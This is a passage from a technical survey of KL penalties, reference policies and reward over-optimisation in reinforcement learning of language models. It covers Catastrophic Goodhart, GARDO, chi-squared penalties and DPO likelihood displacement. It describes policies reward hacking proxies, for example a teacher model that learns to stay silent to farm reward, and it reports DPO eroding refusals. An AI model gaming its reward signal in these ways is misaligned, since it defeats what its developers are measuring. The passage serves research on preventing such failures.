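| *DAPO* | none | long reasoning requires a large change in the policy |
| GLM-5 | none | faster improvement |
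| Kimi K3 | none, and no reference policy | – |
| TMax | tested, then removed | a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward |

Lambert gives two general reasons for the change. First, verifier rewards are harder to over-optimise than reward models, so developers have less need to stay near the original model. Second, long tasks with tools make drift from the sampling policy a more urgent problem than drift from the reference policy. An agent may take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before the agent finishes. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

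Developers have responded by excluding tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the policy sampled them, as in GLM-5, Kimi and DPPO. Removing the penalty also avoids running a second model on every response.

Large drift does not necessarily mean that training has failed. Lambert shows a run without a penalty in which OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, learned from a verifier reward over about a million responses. The reward climbed steadily, while divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. He calls this pattern healthy, though this is only one run.

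A penalty can still help when samples are old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game with a system that generates responses while the policy continues to change. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with a coefficient of 0.005 when the estimate was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. This is probably because keeping every version of the policy near the same reference also keeps the versions near one another, so the reference ratio can indirectly limit the importance ratio.

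Other developers keep the KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to a recent version of the policy being trained, as in *Scaling Up RL*. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

Each reset also allows the policy to drift further from the original model. In the loop example with $\beta = 1$, the first round of training raises the loop's share from 2% to 5%. If each later round starts with a reset and reaches its own optimum, the share rises to 13%, 29% and then 53%. Three resets therefore allow as much looping as a single round with $\beta = 0.25$.

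### Gibberish and mixed languages

A model can earn the reward for a correct final answer without writing readable reasoning. *DAPO* reports that very long responses in its experiments often contained gibberish and repeated words, and attributes this to how GRPO averages its loss. GRPO gives every response equal weight, so each token in a 10,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token response, and training does little to discourage bad patterns in the longer one.

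*DAPO* gives every token equal weight instead. This raised accuracy on a mathematics competition only from 41% to 42%, but it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier. A separate length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480. These changes address the defects more directly than a penalty on all drift would.

Some reasoning models also mix languages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples, often switched between languages within one chain of thought. Its rewards covered the answer and the format, so they didn't discourage switching. A missing KL penalty doesn't seem to be the cause, because DeepSeek used GRPO, whose standard objective includes one. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance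 on other measures.

A weak KL penalty may allow a model to switch languages in its chain of thought if switching helps it solve problems. Suppose that a chain of thought switches language 20 times, and that each switch makes the text 100 times less probable under the reference policy. The switches add $20 \log 100$, or about 92, to the log of the reference ratio. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, this increases the penalty by about 0.09 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, switching increases the expected reward after the penalty whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about nine percentage points.

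## Which reward hacks get past the reference penalty?

The KL penalty discourages a policy from writing text that the reference policy would rarely write. Its size depends on how improbable the text is, not on the text's quality. The penalty for a reward hack can therefore be small, either because the reference policy already writes it fairly often or because the trained policy uses it so seldom that it hardly affects the average.

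### Hacks that are already likely

A policy that always writes the loop from the earlier example, which had a reference probability of 0.02, diverges from the reference by only 3.9 nats (the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms), however long training continues. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.04 points, so a proxy reward that is as little as 0.05 points too high for the loop outweighs it.

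He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, compare two outputs under the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the first factor is 1 and the proxy reward alone determines which response is more common. Suppose a reference policy is equally likely to give a right answer and a wrong one, and a reward model scores the wrong one 0.3 higher because it sounds more confident. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 20 times as often as the right one. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces this to 1.35 times, but no value of $\beta$ makes the right answer more common.

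One reply is that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the reward model scores accurately, not to correct its mistakes on ordinary text, and that a reward model that makes such mistakes needs replacing. GARDO applies the penalty only to outputs with suspicious scores. For each image, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward and subtracts the average share that the image beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.60.

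He and colleagues report that penalising the most suspicious 10% or so of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. In one example, a generator rewarded for legible lettering had learned to draw noisy, blurred shopfronts with readable signs. The approach relies on the other two reward models being right where the proxy is wrong. If all three overrate the same defect, the image isn't flagged as suspicious and the penalty doesn't apply.

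### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Because the KL divergence is an average, a policy can hide an extreme change in a small share of its responses. Suppose that a policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular output, whose reference probability is $10^{-12}$. The divergence is about

$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.230 - 0.010 = 0.220$$

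If the reward model gives that output a score of 10,000, the average reward rises by about 100. Even with $\beta = 1$, the penalty subtracts only 0.22.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this is possible. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Let $\bar F(s)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $s$. The rewards are heavy-tailed if

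$$\lim_{s \to \infty} e^{ks}\, \bar F(s) = \infty \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

Rewards are heavy-tailed if very high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. The theorem is that if heavy-tailed rewards have a finite mean, then for any average reward, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that limit.

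The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold $s$ and raising the probability of scoring above $s$ to $c/s$, while keeping the relative odds of responses within each side of the threshold the same. Responses above the threshold score more than $s$, so for large $s$ the average reward rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is at most about $(c/s) \log (1/\bar F(s))$. With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $s$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $s$ rises.

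The table applies this construction with $c = 100$ to two invented reward distributions. The probability of scoring above $s$ falls as $s^{-3}$ in the first, which is heavy-tailed, and as $e^{-s}$ in the second, which is light-tailed.

| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 | 100 |
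| 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.00004 | 100 |

The policy gains at least 100 points in every row. The reference penalty for this gain is almost zero with the heavy tail and always about 100 nats with the light tail.

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If quality is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference can't have a much higher average quality than the reference. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while quality stays roughly where it started. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading here, since most responses are the same as before.

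### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

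Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it once in 100 times would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points. This is far from the hack in the theorem, which gains a large reward with little divergence, though a stronger search might find better sequences.

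Training also reinforces only the outputs that the policy samples, and a hack with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would appear about once in a trillion samples. The policy could still reach it through a series of more probable steps, each with a slightly higher reward. Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence than to find the policies in their proof.

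A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If the maximum is 1, as with most verifier rewards, the rare output in the example adds at most 0.01 to the average, which is less than the penalty for any $\beta$ above about 0.045. But many recipes use a smaller coefficient. At 0.001, a policy that wrote the same output every time could gain almost one point of reward for a penalty of 0.028. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose rewards are cut off at some limit, so it would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

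Light tails don't guarantee good results either, because the reward model's error may depend on the answer's quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the extreme scores would then belong to mediocre answers, and selecting for still higher scores would stop improving quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why training against real reward models eventually makes answers worse even though the scores look light-tailed.

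### What an imitation can't rule out

The reference policy is usually trained to imitate people from their writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can stay close to the reference policy without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference policy has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy identical to the reference policy then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

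Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the behaviour in its data, and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program $\nu$ that fits the data, there is another, $\nu'$, that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and then pursues a very high reward. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't favour either. The only reason to prefer $\nu$ is that it is shorter. If $\nu'$ is longer by $\Delta$ bits, the weights $w$ that the imitator gives to the two programs satisfy

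$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \ge 2^{-\Delta}$$

The extra length is needed to describe the event, the reward and a procedure for finding a policy that earns it. If this took only 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, so a policy that made the switch would incur a penalty of at most about 14 nats. It would incur this penalty only once, however long it pursued reward afterwards.

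More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can build this imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. They trained a policy to play the teacher in a conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The teacher earned more reward when a separate model rated the tone of the student's reply as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned the teacher 0.5.

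The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. A low coefficient stopped mattering once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a high one prevented the policy from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed a limit of either 10 or 20 nats in each 256-token conversation.

At 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student stopped replying too, and each silent exchange added 0.5 to the reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. At 10 nats, the teacher moved partway to the same strategy. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

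With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, a policy can adopt any behaviour that the reference shows in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the policy diverged more from real teachers than from the reference's imitation of them. Making the conversations longer, with the same total budget, did not make silence less frequent. They therefore advise developers to monitor a response's total divergence instead of its average per token, since the average can be small even when a high-divergence switch in behaviour is followed by a long stretch of low-divergence text.

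The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory predicts that policies with nearly the highest possible reward incur only a small reference penalty because they are simple to describe, whereas silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Repetition may also explain the silence. In most language models, repetition raises the probability of further repetition, so after a few silent turns Mixtral would assign a higher probability to silence even if it were not cautious about unfamiliar situations.

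Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which follows the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the people it imitates. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.001, the reference uses 0.001. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the policy asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from the people's behaviour is no greater than its divergence from this reference. No practical version exists yet, and a policy held this close to human behaviour might miss good solutions that no person would think of.

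### Does the penalty only delay the decline?

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an OpenAI study that used GPT-3 models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They called this model's scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

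They did this in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. The model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

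The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning with invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level by 55 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

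Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline, and more training data for the proxy generally helped too. A larger policy made little difference, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and the gold reward. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

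They also observed that PPO's limit on how far the policy can move from the sampling policy slowed drift from the original model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Stopping early is still worthwhile if training stops near the peak of the gold reward. But developers use a proxy because the gold reward is hard to measure, so they usually don't know where the peak is. A weak penalty may let the policy go well past it, as happened with the confidence rewards that collapsed despite a KL penalty.

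*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those in the dataset. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

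Collecting new judgements during training could help more. If developers divide training into $k$ rounds and train a new proxy for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold reward rises by $b\,d \log k$. This assumes every new proxy is as good as the first, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Penalising large ratios more heavily

A different measure of drift might stop more hacks, but some are worse than the KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues consider limiting the total variation distance from the reference policy. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could move almost 10% of its probability to an output that the reference never produces, even though this would make the KL divergence infinite. They prove that under such a limit only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, which is the wrong result when the reward is flawed.

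The chi-squared divergence is stricter than the KL divergence because it averages the reference ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

The two measures rank the earlier examples in opposite orders.

| Policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| always writes an output with reference probability 0.02 | 3.9 | 49 |
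| writes an output with reference probability $10^{-12}$ once in 100 times | 0.22 | 100 million |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ across the outputs of the reference policy. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference on the two rewards, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

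$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\, \chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy has gained 0.9 standard deviations on the proxy. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

The formula suggests subtracting $\sigma \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the average proxy reward, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. With $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, a policy that gained 100 points from the rare output that scored 10,000 would incur a penalty of about 6,000. A heavy-tailed reward therefore no longer lets a policy evade the penalty, provided that the reward's standard deviation is finite. Developers still need some true rewards to estimate the correlation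 $r$. The chi-squared penalty also can't distinguish a good output from a bad one if both are equally likely under the reference, because the same increase in probability raises both ratios equally.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in language model training, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They ran each setting five times and took the median for the best coefficient.

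| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 16.37 | – |
| proxy reward, no penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| proxy reward, KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| proxy reward, chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both the KL and chi-squared penalties were far better than no penalty. The difference between them is only 0.13, less than the variation among the KL runs, though results with the chi-squared penalty were more consistent. The comparison doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because it doesn't include an unpenalised run stopped near its peak.

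Laidlaw and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues (2024) with an earlier proposal to use the chi-squared divergence in a method similar to DPO, and describe that work as mainly theoretical.

In simulations with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty compared the policies' actions or the results of those actions. In one, a policy controlled insulin doses for patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step was a small change in the policy's actions, but over time it moved the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the actions gave no improvement over the original policy, while penalties on the resulting glucose levels worked much better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they may differ for an agent that uses tools over many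 turns.

### Staying where the reward model is reliable

A policy can move far from its starting point while still producing the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, therefore use the reward model's training data as the boundary. They train a model to predict the next token in that data and call its distribution the behaviour policy, a name that other papers use for the sampling policy. A token with zero probability under this distribution is unsupported, and the method assigns the lowest possible value to choosing one. The method does not penalise supported tokens, however much their probabilities change.

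To test the idea, Dai and colleagues collected responses from ordinary training runs and compared the proxy's rankings with those of a larger reward model. The rankings matched in 75.91% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and in 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training continued.

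This is good evidence that the boundary marks a real drop in accuracy. But even inside it, the proxy is wrong about a quarter of the time, and nothing discourages a policy from exploiting those mistakes. A loop of ordinary words could also consist entirely of supported tokens. In practice, the boundary needs a cutoff above zero, because a neural network gives every token a nonzero probability.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty that doesn't use token probabilities. Its reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers and is trained to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers in this compressed form, far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning.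 The penalty grows with this distance, measured relative to how much normal responses vary in each direction.

With this design, a policy could reword its answers freely as long as their compressed versions stayed within the normal range, whereas a KL penalty would penalise the rewording. The share of outliers can also serve as a warning to stop training, even when nobody can measure the true reward. But the penalty works only for hacks whose compressed versions are outliers, and a confident wrong answer of the kind the original model often gave may not be one.

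### Selecting among answers instead of training

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits the reference ratio. An output can win only if it is among the $n$ samples, so selection can make it at most $n$ times as probable as before. With 100 samples, an output with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ has at most one chance in 10 billion of appearing, whatever its score. But common hacks get through easily. If loops have a probability of 0.02 and the proxy always ranks them first, best-of-100 sampling will choose a loop 87% of the time.

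Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the answer with the highest proxy score is often one that the proxy overrates. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. It therefore has at most one peak, which makes it practical to search for the best $n$.

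Soft best-of-$n$, a gentler version, picks one of the samples at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, where $R$ is the sample's score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts. With $\lambda = 5$ and two samples that score 0.9 and 0.8, it picks the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time, while ordinary best-of-$n$ always does. The randomness allows for some error in the proxy.

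Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost the same as the best policy under a KL penalty, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats at the same average proxy reward. Developers could therefore try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each. Their method for finding the best setting needs a set of responses with both true and proxy scores, so people or a more reliable judge still have to rate some responses.

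## Why can ratio-based training make good answers less likely?

In the methods so far, the reference ratio restrains a policy trained on some other reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, uses the ratio itself as the reward. It widens the gap between the two answers' reference ratios, so the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. GRPO, which uses the importance ratio, can also make correct answers less probable.

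### How DPO scores a pair of answers

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains how DPO runs this relation in reverse. If a policy $\pi$ is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

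The first term is the policy's implicit reward for the answer. The second is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO assumes that a judge's choice depends on the difference between the two rewards, and trains the policy to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

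where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ turns the difference into a probability.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose both answers have a log-probability of −50 under the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| both answers fall | −60 | −90 | 30 | 0.05 |
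| preferred rises, rejected falls | −35 | −65 | 30 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less probable than before training. In the third, it is about 3.3 million times more probable, yet the loss is the same. Dividing by the reference probability doesn't prevent this, because that probability is fixed for each answer and only sets the starting point for the gap.

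A KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over everything the policy writes, so it would include new kinds of output, whereas DPO's loss contains only the two answers in each pair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses and two judgements, one in favour of the first response over the second and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also of one that gives each of them 0.1% and puts the other 99.8% on the third response, which no judge has seen.

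A bad solution can have a low loss, and training can reach one because answers share parameters in a neural network. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers the probability of answers that resemble it, which can include the preferred answer. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for every answer, a small DPO update would always make the preferred answer more probable.

### Where the lost probability goes

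*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and shows that it can happen even with one prompt and one-token answers.

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's list matches the hidden embedding, the more probable the token. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected token's list.

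Suppose each list has only one number, which measures how positive the token is. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the embedding in the positive direction, because "No" is less negative. This helps "Yes" most. In the table, each step multiplies a token's probability by $e$ to the power of its number and then rescales.

| Token | Number | Before | After one step | After two steps |
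|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| No | −1 | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| Yes | 1 | 5% | 29% | 75% |

"No" goes from 18 times as probable as "Never" to 133 times, as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred reply and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

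| Model | Preference | Before | Lowest | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | none of note |

The largest fall, in the last row, was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes". The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The shifts to an opposite meaning tended to occur when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

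The same thing happened when the researchers used DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the researchers labelled a refusal as better than a response that complied. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Making the rejected refusals less likely had made refusals in general less likely, although nothing in the training rewarded the models for being helpful.

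### Finding the harmful pairs

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $s^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and $s^-$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$s^+ \cdot s^- - \|s^+\|^2$$

Suppose $s^+$ is (3, 0). The score is −9 if the rejected answer is very different, with $s^-$ at (0, 3), and 0 if $s^-$ equals $s^+$. If the rejected answer is similar but longer, with $s^-$ at (6, 0), the score is 9. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood, which makes long rejected answers a particular risk.

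The prediction held on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. The researchers trained models on five groups of 512 pairs, sorted by score. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell more in the groups with higher scores and rose somewhat in the groups with low scores. Earlier work had suggested spotting harmful pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that number did not predict the fall.

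For the refusal experiment, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a term that directly rewards the likelihood of the preferred answer also prevented the fall in refusals without discarding any pairs, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

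Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. Refusals may be an unusually bad case because the alternative to refusing is complying, which the training was meant to prevent.

### When a lower likelihood goes with better answers

Some fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is to be expected. Developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred answers before they use DPO, so those answers are roughly typical samples from it. The average log of their reference ratios is then approximately

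$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This average is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier "yes" or "no" example, it is −0.51, even though "yes" has become much more common.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested how such movement affects quality. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the preferred answers became less likely, the models' win rate first rose and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of drift, models often did best after training on only a quarter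 of the data.

Ratio-based training replaces the reward model with the policy's implicit reward, which a limited set of preference pairs leaves largely unconstrained on other answers. During training, a lower loss or better accuracy at ranking the pairs did not reliably go with a higher win rate. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to over-optimisation.

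Shi and colleagues also found the best results in a middle range, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. The models that won most often did not combine the highest likelihood for preferred answers with the lowest for rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods were associated with worse results after about 1,000 steps. The likelihood of preferred answers had no significant correlation with the length of the models' own answers, so length alone does not explain the drawbacks of a high likelihood.

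They then added a term that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred answer, as the developers of Llama 3.1 did. The term made little difference when it barely changed the likelihood, and a higher likelihood could again lower the win probability. Razin and colleagues, however, found the same kind of term useful in their refusal experiment. Both results seem plausible, because the term can stop probability from moving to harmful answers, but raising the likelihood further has no clear benefit once that danger has passed.

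Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that the likelihood has fallen too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy of these tokens after an initial rise. Suppose only two tokens matter, the one in the preferred answer and a rival.

| Stage | Preferred token | Rival | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
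| late | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Entropy rises as the two probabilities approach each other and falls once the rival becomes more likely. With DPO and IPO, the win probability often began to fall when entropy did. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, but the early and late stages in this example have the same entropy, so a switch from rising to falling entropy seems a more reliable signal.

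The second sign is that the combined probability of the ten tokens falls. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. Sampling then picks unlikely tokens more often, and the model may start to mix languages. A developer who watched only entropy would miss this failure.

### Correct answers in online training

Sampling new answers during training does not remove the problem. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including tokens in correct steps.

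Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how this affects correct answers. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem, and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they made a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the original model. The right answers to some problems barely gained likelihood, and with DeepSeek-1.5B a significant share became less likely. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

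The smallest gains tended to occur when a wrong answer was almost right, or was right but in the wrong format. In one problem, the task was to count the odd primes below 30, of which there are nine. One wrong answer followed the same steps as a right one but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and gave eight. Penalising the whole answer also penalised the correct definitions and lists in it. Clipping couldn't prevent this, because it has no effect on the first update.

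When the researchers removed all penalties for wrong answers, the likelihood of the right answers to many problems rose several times as much as it had with penalties. But after full training without penalties, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 39.84% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.14% with ordinary GRPO. Penalties are useful overall, even though they limit how much more likely some correct answers become.

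Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty only for the tokens in wrong answers that did most to lower the likelihood of right ones. They identified these tokens with a version of Razin and colleagues' embedding comparison. In the single-update test, this raised the likelihood of right answers on every problem. The gains in accuracy after full training were small:

| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
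|---|---|---|
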